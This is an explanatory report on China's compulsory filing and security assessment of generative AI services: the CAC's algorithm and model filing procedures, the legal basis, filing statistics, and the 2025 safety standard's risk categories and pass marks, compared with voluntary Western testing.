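# China's compulsory filing and security assessment of AI models, compared with voluntary testing in the West

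## What does Chinese law require, and how does that differ from testing by agreement?

A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public in China must put the service through a security assessment and file it with the state, and in practice it must do both before launch. Generative AI means models that produce text, images, audio or video on request; the chatbot is the best-known kind. Developers train these models on very large collections of data and cannot list in advance everything a finished model will write or help with, so governments have looked for ways to examine models from outside. In China the job falls to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which runs the filing system through a central office and provincial offices. The CAC came to prominence in 2013 with a crackdown on social media, according to the foreword to DigiChina's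 *Translation* (2018) of one of its earlier rules, and it is the country's main regulator of online content. (DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy.)

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government-backed AI safety institutes that study and test advanced AI. They have relied mainly on voluntary access, which a developer may limit, delay or withdraw. A developer that refuses access can generally still release its model. Chinese officials have compelled access, since they can make an examination a condition of launch, and a provider that refuses the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) risks losing its home market.

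Britain has one compulsory register of algorithms, but it is unrelated to the testing of commercial models. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compared it with the Chinese system and found nearly opposite designs. The British register covers tools that government bodies use. Each body describes its own tools, and one that fails to register a tool can still deploy it.

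### What "safety" covers

The power to compel a test determines who decides whether it takes place, but not what the testers look for. That is harder to establish because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security, and officials apply it to very different things. Nine Chinese agencies used the word throughout their guiding opinions on algorithms, published in September 2021. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) renders it as "safe" where the agencies call for reliable algorithms and as "security" where they describe the system of supervision. The agencies also listed "ideological security," social fairness and the rights of internet users among the things that badly used algorithms endanger.

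Rules and tests for AI models can serve three aims. Political content control makes a model avoid or rewrite statements that the authorities do not permit. Ordinary user protection covers privacy, fraud, discrimination and the treatment of minors, which a consumer or data protection agency would handle elsewhere. Prevention of catastrophic harm concerns dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could cause large-scale damage, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or acting outside human control. Western safety institutes are best known for their work on the third aim.

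The main Chinese rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, cover two of the three aims in detail but do not mention weapons, hacking or loss of control over a model. Article 4 lists what every service must respect; the full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The list begins with the "Core Socialist Values" and a ban on content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity; the same clause bans terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. The list also covers discrimination, intellectual property, fair competition, other people's health, reputation and privacy, and transparency and accuracy. Providers must also keep minors from becoming addicted (Article 10) and may not collect unnecessary personal information (Article 11).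 The ban on content "endangering national security" could perhaps be stretched to cover weapons, hacking or loss of control, but it appears in a list about speech.

A single measure can serve more than one aim, as when a label on synthetic video protects people from fraud and also helps the authorities suppress rumors. The distinction between these aims matters most when someone claims that a model has passed a "safety" assessment, because a model can follow the rules on forbidden political topics and still give competent help to a hacker.

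### From online forums to an algorithm register

In China, a chatbot must undergo a security assessment if it has "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". The CAC used the same criterion in November 2018, when it introduced a security assessment for internet services. Article 2 of the 2018 rules covers forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, streaming and similar services, plus any other service that gives people a channel for public opinion or could incite them to "specific activities". Under those rules, the operator carries out the assessment itself or hires a third party, and must submit the report before launching a new service. Officials then review the report and inspect the company on site if they think it necessary.

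The 2018 assessment had eight headings. Companies had to examine, among other things, their moderation staff, how they verify users' real identities, what logs they keep, how they stop unlawful information from spreading, and how they would support the police and state security bodies with data. One heading covers both the protection of personal data and the risk of "losing control over social mobilization". The security assessment therefore began as a check on whether a platform could control its users and what they posted.

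Concern about algorithms came a little later. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traced the wording of the first algorithm rules back through state media to concerns about the news app Toutiao, whose automated feed threatened the Communist Party's ability to choose which stories readers saw. In 2020 a magazine article about delivery algorithms that were pushing food couriers into danger caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had added protections for workers. In Sheehan's account, control over news was the first concern, but journalists, sociologists and companies all changed the rules, which is a good reason not to treat them as pure censorship.

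The 2021 guiding opinions set out a non-binding plan for the next three years. Under it, the agencies were to build a filing system and form specialized technical teams to assess algorithms, including their "ideological, social justice, moral, ethical" risks.

Binding rules on recommendation algorithms then took effect on March 1, 2022. They created algorithm filing (算法备案), the older and lighter of today's two procedures. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), Article 24 requires a provider whose service has public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities to file within ten working days of starting the service. The provider must submit its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the algorithm type, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. Article 25 gives officials little discretion. If the papers are complete, they grant the filing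 within 30 working days; otherwise they refuse and explain why. A provider that does not file, or that files false papers, risks a warning and, in grave cases, a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to roughly $14,000).

Article 27 also requires the same providers to conduct a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations", which the article does not name. The CAC later extended both duties, filing after launch and the security assessment, to chatbots. The rules already covered generative algorithms, since Article 2 counts "generative or synthetic–type" technology as a form of algorithmic recommendation.

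In August 2022 the CAC published a first batch of thirty filings from firms such as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Each was usually a single page with six short answers that revealed almost nothing. The social media company Weibo, for example, said it ranked trending searches by adding up search, discussion and dissemination popularity and multiplying the total by an interaction rate, which an outsider could have guessed. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) used screenshots in the register's user manual to show that companies had to tell the government more. They had to name each open-source and self-built dataset used in training, give its source, state whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information, and upload the security self-assessment. Other pages had headings such as "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism",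 but the manual did not show their contents.

Sheehan and Du found no sign that the register gave the government code or direct access to algorithms, although some observers had assumed that it received the algorithms themselves. They also doubted whether the CAC had the staff to make use of the technical material it did receive. At one meeting, ByteDance employees reportedly used metaphors to explain their system to officials. Sheehan and Du wrote in December 2022, so their finding concerns algorithm filing in its original form and not the stricter procedure that came later. At that point the system was far from model testing, since officials were collecting documents and using them to decide what to ask for next.

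China's rules on "deep synthesis" took effect on January 10, 2023. Chinese technology companies had promoted the term as a milder substitute for "deepfakes", but the rules define it broadly enough to cover question-and-answer dialogue and most of what people now call generative AI. According to AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), the rules extend filing to "technical supporters", the firms that supply a model to other firms. Providers must verify users' identities and review both what users type in and what the system produces. Anyone who offers tools for editing faces or voices, or for generating scenes that might involve national security or the nation's image, must carry out a security assessment or hire a professional body to do it. Article 13 requires app stores to check a service's assessment and filing, and to refuse or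 remove services that break the rules.

The older register now mostly lists generative AI. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 entities on it in November 2025. Generative AI services made up 67.3% of the entries, and technical support for such services made up another 20%.

### How the 2023 draft became softer

The CAC published draft measures on generative AI on April 11, 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. In July, the CAC and six other central agencies issued the final Interim Measures, which differ a good deal from the draft and took effect on August 15.

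| Matter | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Covered | Exempt if the mainland public gets no service from it |
| Security assessment | Every provider submits one to the CAC before serving the public | Only providers whose services have public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity; no stated deadline |
| Accuracy | Generated content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
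| Training data | Providers answer for the legality of sources and must be able to ensure truth and diversity | Providers use lawful sources and take effective measures to improve quality |
| Users' real names | Providers must require them | No such clause |
| Forbidden output | Providers filter it and prevent a repeat within three months, for instance by retraining | Providers stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
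| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | None of its own; warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

The left-hand column comes from AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). Some of the draft's demands were nearly impossible to meet. Read literally, Article 4 would have made every factual error a violation, and no developer could promise that a language model would never make one. The law firm Han Kun (2023) described the final text as more tolerant of immature services and more concerned with encouraging innovation, and the comparison supports that description.

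But the concessions were mainly on engineering and commercial matters. The final text kept the clause on socialist values and the list of banned political content. Some of the other deletions also changed less than they seem to. The Library of Congress noted in *China* (2023) that the duty to collect users' real identities had been removed, but the deep synthesis rules, which also cover most chatbots, contain the same duty. One change moved away from preventing serious harm. The draft listed writing malicious software among the types of misuse for which a provider must suspend or cut off a user, while the final text refers only to "illegal activities".

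Article 19 also obliges providers to cooperate with inspections, to explain the sources and types of their training data, their labeling rules and the mechanisms of their algorithms, and to give "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance". This is the closest the Interim Measures come to giving the CAC a general power of compelled access. It applies to inspections at any time, and officials who take part must keep trade secrets confidential. The article does not specify whether technical support could include a model's trained parameters. Article 20 covers providers that inspectors cannot reach. If a service from outside the mainland breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it by technical means.

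### Article 17 and the services it catches

The legal core of the system is Article 17, which requires providers of generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out security assessments under the relevant state provisions and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms.

On its own, the sentence does not require a review before launch. For the filing, it refers to the 2022 rules, which allow ten working days after the service starts. The April draft required the assessment before launch, following the procedure in the 2018 rules, but the final text dropped both the deadline and the mention of those rules. The 2018 rules could still impose a deadline if they are among the "relevant state provisions", because they require the report before a new service goes online. That reading is plausible, but it relies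 on a reference that the drafters removed.

In practice, the authorities went further than the written rules. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. By then the authorities had added a second procedure alongside algorithm filing, called model filing (生成式人工智能服务备案). Companies submit documents and test results, and officials try out the model themselves before they accept it. One of the lawyers said that practice had started first and that formal lawmaking might follow. Two years later, Pi and colleagues still found no explicit legal basis for model filing's mix of online forms, consultations and testing.

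Scholars have disagreed over whether filing amounts to licensing. In Bit Wise, Angela Huyue Zhang relayed lawyers' observation that many firms merely register their assessments with local CAC offices and need no license before launch. Matt Sheehan thought regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Zhang's view has formal support, because Article 23 of the Interim Measures deals with administrative permits separately and requires them only where another law does. The two may also have been partly describing different procedures, since algorithm filing is close to a formality. For public chatbots, however, the evidence favors Sheehan. The lawyers told Bit Wise that officials get access before launch and can keep a product offline until they are satisfied. A company never formally fails, but adjusts its model and tries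 again. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, written by practitioners in 2026, describes filing and assessment as steps that a provider completes before launch.

The trigger is also vague. Neither the 2022 rules nor the Interim Measures define "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capability", and the 2018 list was written for services where people talk to one another. A chatbot that answers one user in private does not obviously fit that description, but the authorities have read these terms broadly. According to Pi and colleagues, the trigger now covers all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users, wherever the developer is based. Bit Wise reports anecdotes of officials applying it even to some products meant only for business customers. This vagueness gives companies a reason to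 ask the CAC first, which gives officials more influence than a precise threshold would.

Whether Article 17 applies also depends on a model's audience, not its capability. A modest chatbot on a public website is covered, but Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the mainland public, so a laboratory can use a far stronger model internally without falling under Article 17. "Mainland" is meant literally, since a translator's note to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* explains that the legal term for the country's territory excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A Chinese company can therefore serve customers abroad without going through Article 17, and Bit Wise thought some might launch overseas first while waiting for approval at home.

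The exemption for unreleased models covers a significant share of Chinese models. The technology news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that about 45% of them had completed filing. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305, and may never have meant to put them online. If the purpose is to control what the public reads, the exemption does not weaken the rules, because no one outside sees an unreleased model's output. But it leaves a large gap in preventing catastrophic harm, because thieves can steal a dangerous model before release, its developers can misuse it, and it can act on its own inside the company's network.

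### Legal rank and the amendment of January 2026

China has no general AI law. The filing system rests on departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue under delegated authority. These rules bind companies but rank below the laws of the National People's Congress and the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Technical standards rank lower still. Those with the prefix GB are mandatory, while those with GB/T are recommended, and no one can enforce them directly. The 2025 safety standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is recommended, although Pi and colleagues describe it as the working benchmark for model filing.

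Because the rules have low legal rank, the CAC could write and revise them quickly, and three sets took effect between March 2022 and August 2023. Their low rank also means the Interim Measures have to rely on other laws for most of their penalties. Article 21 refers to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and others. Where those have no applicable provision, officials can only issue warnings, criticize the provider publicly, order corrections or suspend the service.

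The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law on October 28, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A new Article 20 brings AI into the law for the first time. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, the state undertakes to support research on algorithms, training data resources and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to "strengthen risk monitoring, assessment, and safety supervision". The article imposes no detailed duty on providers and does not mention filing, so the 2023 system continues on the same legal basis, under a statute that now endorses assessment in general terms. In Legal Daily's *理响中国·良法善治* (2026), a commentary published during the national cybersecurity week in September, Fang Yu read the clause as an outline of how China means to approach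 AI risk in future. That reading seems about right, since the provision so far obliges no company to do anything.

*China* (Library of Congress, 2026) puts the new maximum fine for failing to meet cybersecurity protection duties at 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million) for operators of critical infrastructure and 2 million yuan for other network operators. Under the amended Article 69, any network operator that fails to stop or remove prohibited information can be fined up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are especially severe, and the authorities may close its website or application. A chatbot company that doesn't operate critical infrastructure therefore faces a maximum fine five times higher for leaving banned content online than for neglecting its cybersecurity. None of the amended penalty clauses mentions a failure to file.

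Newer rules have mostly extended protections for users. Measures on labeling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Since July 15, 2026, another set of rules has governed services that imitate a human personality and build an emotional relationship with the user. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, providers' main duties are to watch for dependence, step in when a user shows extreme emotions, and offer no virtual companions to minors. The rules also repeat earlier bans on content that endangers national security or spreads rumors. Unlike Article 17, they include a numerical trigger. Companion services must undergo a CAC security assessment when they reach thresholds such as one million registered users, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

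China may later pass a general AI statute. The State Council's legislative plan of May 2026 calls for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, but the government has published no draft. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led a proposal by scholars, the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, which would create a dedicated AI regulator and a licensing system for high-risk AI activities. Licensing would make approval before launch a statutory requirement for the services it covered. Such approval now rests on an undefined phrase and the CAC's practice.

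## What must a company do before it may launch a model in China?

A company that has built a chatbot for the Chinese public normally starts with algorithm filing and then does model filing, which takes far more work. Chinese lawyers call this a "dual registration system" (双备案制). A company whose product only calls a model another firm has filed can use registration instead of model filing.

The written rules describe only part of this process. Much of the rest of this account comes from the lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise in 2024 and from the Guangzhou city government's undated guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, which confirms much of what the lawyers said. The guide explains procedure but has no legal force, and other provinces may do things differently.

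### Algorithm filing

The company first has to identify itself. According to Pi and colleagues, it uploads its business license, its legal representative's identity document, a signed commitment letter, and the record or license that websites and apps in mainland China need. It also names one person as responsible for the algorithm and proves that this person works there. Under the Guangzhou guide, the company can describe the algorithm only after officials approve this information.

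The main document is a self-assessment report on a CAC template. The CAC has seven templates for different kinds of algorithm. Two are for generative AI, one for companies that serve the public and one for companies that supply models to other firms. Companies must answer questions about model security and data security on both of these, but not on the templates for recommendation and search. The company also explains how users reach each function, how many people use the product each month and how it protects minors. A single model can need two filings. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its own app and website and once for the products it sells to businesses.

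The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cover this entire stage, and a CAC manual explains the online form. Providers must report later changes within ten working days.

### The model filing dossier

Bit Wise's sources disagreed about how model filing begins. Some said that companies apply, others that the CAC always asks first, once the algorithm filing is complete. In Guangzhou the company makes the first move: it contacts the provincial CAC office, which gives it a filing form. The company then runs its own tests and puts together a dossier with these main documents:

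- a security self-assessment report on the service
- the service agreement that users accept, and the privacy policy
- data annotation rules, the instructions for people who label or grade training examples
- a keyword blocking list, with the words that the service filters
- the test questions that the company used to evaluate the model

The company also describes its training data, how its algorithm works and how it moderates content. It writes the whole dossier itself, so an official who reads nothing else learns only what controls the company says it has.

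Only part of the dossier has a clear basis in the Interim Measures. Article 17 requires the security assessment, and other articles require providers to write annotation rules and sign service agreements with their users. No article requires a company to submit these before launch, and none mentions a keyword list or a set of test questions. The 2025 safety standard, which is only recommended, covers both and sets the pass marks.

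### Test accounts as a form of access

The company also gives officials accounts on the unreleased product, so they can check the dossier against the product itself. Under the Guangzhou guide, the company provides two kinds of account, one with the added moderation layer and one without it, along with details of the programming interface.

The second, unfiltered account makes the access much more useful. A commercial chatbot usually consists of a model plus separate filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers. A tester who puts the same question to both accounts can see whether the model itself declines to answer or a filter blocks the exchange. If testers had only the filtered account, a company could use a long list of banned words to hide a poorly trained model. Officials get the unfiltered account before the product is released to the public, and ordinary users never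 get one.

The accounts let officials observe only how the model behaves. Officials can type in prompts and read the answers, and could presumably use the programming interface to run large batches of questions automatically. Neither the guide nor the lawyers' descriptions mention access to the model's parameters or training code, or any chance to train the model further. Testing through prompts works well for finding forbidden sentences, which a tester can recognize on sight, but less well for finding abilities that a model shows only after extra training or with the right tools.

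Less is known about who does the testing. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced it to third parties, which they did not name. All the insiders interviewed expected content security to be the main concern. Pi and colleagues, who worked from public documents, could not observe how officials check technical submissions and doubted that the authorities could verify them fully.

Test accounts are a condition of launch in practice, but the legal basis for this is weak. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to give inspectors technical support, which could include a test account, but it does not make launch depend on providing one.

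### Testing, retraining and the filing number

In Guangdong province, at least, the provincial office checks the company's documents and tests the product. Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded documents. If the product falls short, the company corrects its documents or adjusts the model based on the office's feedback, then resubmits. The lawyers described several rounds of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on selected examples) before the officials were satisfied.

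After the province approves the product, the central CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. A product that passes receives a filing number, while one that fails has to go through the filing again. The Guangzhou guide sets no time limit for either review and no maximum number of attempts, so a company cannot work out a launch date from the published procedure.

Officials can influence a model a good deal without issuing a formal order, by commenting on answers they dislike and letting the company decide how to retrain. The published procedure leaves no public record of those comments.

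Once filings are accepted, the provincial offices announce them on a rolling basis, and the central CAC compiles them into national lists, recently every two months. The company must display the model's name and filing number prominently in its app or on the product page. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest such list, repeats this requirement. The binding rules on deep synthesis impose a similar duty for algorithm filing numbers.

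### One company, three products

A kitchen appliance company that wants an AI assistant to answer questions about repairs has different obligations depending on who will use the assistant and whose model it runs on. *企业AI备案了吗？*, by Zhu and Lü (2026), two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, gives the fullest account of these distinctions.

**Only staff use it.** If the company puts the assistant on an internal system for its repair technicians, it in principle needs neither model filing nor registration, because it isn't offering a service to the public. It still has to follow the laws on personal information and data security, for example when a technician uploads a customer's address.

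**Customers use it, and it calls a filed model.** The appliance maker adds the assistant to its customer app and sends each question through an interface to a model that a large AI developer has already filed. Because it offers the answers under its own name, the company is a provider and needs to register with the local CAC office. Writing its own instructions for the model, fixing the format of the answers and letting the model look things up in the repair manuals do not normally change the procedure. Many firms assume that the developer's filing covers them. Zhu and Lü describe one that did so until local officials told it during an inspection to complete the proper procedure.

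A company can register a product only if it is built on a filed model. If the product uses a model that nobody has filed in China, including a foreign one, the company has to consider a full model filing, even if it accesses the model through an interface.

A company might fine-tune an open-weight model on years of repair records, run it on its own servers and launch a customer app under its own name. If nobody has filed the original model, the company needs model filing, with the whole dossier and both rounds of review.

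The case is harder when the original developer has filed the open-weight model. The CAC allows registration only if a company "directly calls" a filed model, and the appliance maker no longer does so once it has substantially retrained the model. But the public rules do not specify how much retraining rules out registration. Zhu and Lü suggest considering whether the model's weights have changed, whether its abilities have changed substantially, whether the company controls the model independently, and who is responsible for the output.

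These factors can conflict. A common technique trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, which may change the model's answers a great deal while leaving the original weights untouched. A company that runs an unmodified copy on its own servers, by contrast, controls the model but has changed nothing about it. The CAC allows registration for products that call a filed model through an interface "or other means" (其他方式), which might cover such a copy. A careful company would ask its provincial office before it starts training.

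Both customer versions probably need an algorithm filing too. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案？*, the law firm Guantao advises companies to assume that almost any information service for the public needs one.

### Registration or license?

Angela Huyue Zhang saw the procedure as registration, while Matt Sheehan saw it as something like a license. Its details let us test these views more closely. Registration requires officials only to check that the papers are complete, and the company need not wait for their opinion of the product, whereas licensing requires them to judge the product and approve it before launch.

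In principle, Chinese administrative law is closer to Zhang's view. Wang (2023), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, examined filing duties in general, which appear in about 110 laws and 270 administrative regulations. Wang argues that a filing duty in principle requires someone to give the state information but does not forbid the activity. But Wang also lists "filing-style licensing" (备案式许可) among the known abuses. The article came out in early 2023, before the Interim Measures, so Chinese lawyers already had a term for the practice Sheehan later described.

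Guangzhou's model filing procedure supports Sheehan's account at nearly every step. Officials test the product, the company must change the model if it does poorly, and only the central CAC can issue the filing number. Pi and colleagues likewise describe model filing as a substantive review and algorithm filing as a procedural check.

Apple's experience also suggests, though less firmly, that a filing is more than a notice. On July 15, 2026, the CAC published the filings of seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, according to the Beijing News's *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, treated the filing as permission to launch and named Alibaba and Baidu as Apple's local partners. China Daily's October headline, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026), also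 used the word "approved". Apple had offered the service in the United States since 2024. If a filing were only a notice, Apple could have launched in China and filed afterward. The review may not explain the whole delay, however, since Apple also had to find partners and adapt the product.

On July 31, 2023, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services because they lacked a required license, according to Han Kun. The removal has little to do with the CAC's model filing, since the store cited the deep synthesis rules and licenses that included one from the industry ministry. But the notice does show that businesses already saw such services as needing permission in the summer of 2023.

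Zhang's reading fits the lighter procedures better. Algorithm filing is registration in both law and practice. Pi and colleagues put the registration of applications in the same group and describe it as record-keeping without substantive prior approval. The Guangzhou guide contradicts them. Under the guide, filings and registrations go through the same six steps, including the technical test and the central review, and the only difference is that registrations don't need a security assessment report. However, the CAC has repeatedly assigned registration to local offices. The guide may have merged the two procedures for brevity, or Guangdong may test registered applications as well.

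So model filing is a license in practice, although no law calls it one. In algorithm filing, the authorities face a deadline and must give reasons for a refusal, but a company filing a model can wait indefinitely and may never receive a decision to contest. Chinese scholars disagree on whether filing is a legal act. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, wants to treat algorithm filing as a mere administrative fact, while Wang rejects that label for administrative filings generally. Another Chinese law article, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, calls for clear duties on the authorities to accept papers, tell applicants what to correct and apply review standards suited to the type of filing.

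The informal arrangement suits the state because officials can change what they ask for without waiting for new legislation. Bit Wise pointed out that a system able to keep models offline could one day help govern the risks of the most advanced AI, even if officials now use it mainly to control content.

### How many services have filed

By August 2024, the CAC had accepted 190 model filings. By October 31, 2026, it had accepted 1,245, and local offices had registered 955 applications. Figures for the months between come from Zhu and Lü, Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The totals for the end of February and the end of August were calculated by subtraction from the later figures.

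| Date | Model filings | Registered applications | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | not given | Bit Wise |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 | calculated from Digital Policy Alert |
| April 30, 2026 | 868 | 530 | Zhu and Lü |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 | TMTPost |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | calculated from the CAC |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | the CAC |

The CAC accepted about 34 model filings a month between August 2024 and February 2026, and about 63 a month from May to October 2026. Registrations grew even faster, reaching 112 a month in September and October. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign that made missing filings and registrations a priority, which probably led some existing services to file or register. Growth in the number of AI products would also increase the numbers, and the totals don't show how much of the rise came from each.

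Beijing accounts for about a quarter of all model filings. It had 325 as of October 28, 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Most filings are still for ordinary online services, but some are now for new kinds of product. Cheng (2026), in *国家网信办：7至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, counted seven services that run on phones among the July and August filings. The next batch included three more and one service that imitates a human companion.

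Registration has also reduced the number of products that go through model filing. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline model filing and lower its cost for companies. By October 2026 more than two fifths of all accepted products had gone through registration. But the choice between the two procedures depends on whether someone has already filed the underlying model. A harmless repair assistant on a fine-tuned model goes through the full procedure, while an app that gives medical advice through a filed model may only need to register. This makes some sense because officials have already tested the filed model, but it doesn't sort products by risk, as the lawyer said the CAC was considering.

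These figures do not give a refusal rate, because the CAC publishes the filings it accepts but not the number of companies that applied. The 36kr estimate of May 2024 cannot fill this gap, since its total included academic models that may never have sought a filing. Even a full list of applications would be hard to interpret, because companies can keep trying. A product that fails three times before it is accepted might appear in the statistics as a single success, and a company that gives up after the first round of comments might never appear. The number of rounds and the time from first submission to acceptance would better indicate how strict officials are, but the CAC does not publish those either.

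### What the public can see

Pi and colleagues studied the algorithm register, which had 5,822 entries in November 2025. That figure is not comparable with the 1,245 model filings, because the register also covers recommendation, search and scheduling algorithms, and a company can appear in it without having filed a model. Roughly 5,100 of the entries were for generative AI, while model filings and registered applications together came to fewer than 1,300 three months later. Some of the gap arises because firms file the same model twice or supply only business customers. The gap also fits what the lawyers said, that many companies complete only the algorithm filing.

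Local subsidies may have added to the number of filings. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for each algorithm filing, and several other local governments pay companies that file. A small firm can gain from filing an algorithm that regulators might never have asked about. About 76% of the companies and institutions in the register have only one entry, but it is unknown how many of them filed for the money.

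Each public entry gives little more than the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, its main purpose and the filing number. The company also publishes a short, plain-language description of how the algorithm works. The authorities do not release the self-assessment, the details of the training data, the blocked keywords, the test questions, the test results or any feedback that led a company to retrain its model.

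Together, the entries show which companies are active. Tencent had 33 entries, ByteDance 23, Baidu 19 and DeepSeek only two. DeepSeek's first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before the company released the model that made it famous. An outsider reading the register that summer would have had no reason to notice it, because entries don't indicate how capable a model is.

The published lists also seem to omit most changes made to a model after acceptance. For September and October 2026, the CAC reported a change to only one of more than 1,100 existing filings. Developers update their models far more often than that, so an entry is a poor guide to the version in use.

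Until recently the register was also awkward to search, because the CAC released it in batches of Word documents that researchers had to download and combine by hand. On November 9, 2026, the CAC replaced the old algorithm filing website with a single system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services. Its *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026) says the public can also look up filings there. The notice does not mention any plan to publish test results or unsuccessful applications.

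## What does the security assessment test?

The CAC does not publish the security self-assessments that companies submit, but the standard companies follow in writing them is public. It is GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (the 2025 safety standard), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on November 1, 2025. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* calls the Interim Measures fairly abstract, and the sample sizes and pass marks come from the 2025 safety standard.

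TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC's guidance and managed the drafting. About 40 organizations took part, some of them companies that have to pass the tests. They included DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, as well as universities, the national computer emergency response center and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

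Most of the current standard's content dates from February 2024, when the committee released a technical document, TC260-003. That document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), has the same title as the later standard, the same 31 risks and almost the same numbers. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, it gave companies clear criteria for the security assessment in Article 17.

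### Thirty-one risks in five groups

An answer counts as clean under the 2025 safety standard if it contains none of the 31 risks.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions | Minimum keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age | 450 | 900 |
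| Commercial wrongs | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 100 | none |
| Rights of individuals | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 | none |
| Reliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers | 40 | none |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 | 2,500 |

The last two columns multiply the minimum for each risk by the number of risks in the group. A company needs at least 2,000 questions and 10,000 keywords overall, so it can choose the topics of the 870 questions and 7,500 keywords not covered by these minimums. The reliability group is for services such as medical information, psychological counseling and finance.

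The political rules are all in the first group, but only three of its eight risks are plainly political: incitement to subvert state power, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. Three more cover content that Western companies also restrict: terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence and pornography. The last two, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, can be political, depending on who applies them. So three to five of the 31 risks are political.

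China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the standard covers the safety of users but puts the regime's political security first. The keyword minimums support this. Each risk in the first group needs 200 keywords and each form of discrimination needs 100, while the other 14 risks need none. But the report goes too far when it says the test questions aren't the standard ones about issues like suicide or radicalization. A company needs at least 50 questions on terrorism and extremism and at least 20 on harm to people's physical or mental health, which could well include suicide. The list of risks shows only what companies have to test for. Researchers have separately measured how the companies' models answer political questions.

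### The tests and their pass marks

Seven tests in the 2025 safety standard have a numerical pass mark.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | no number given | at most 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | at least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | at least 98% clean |
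| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | at least 90% clean |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | at least 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | at least 95% refused |
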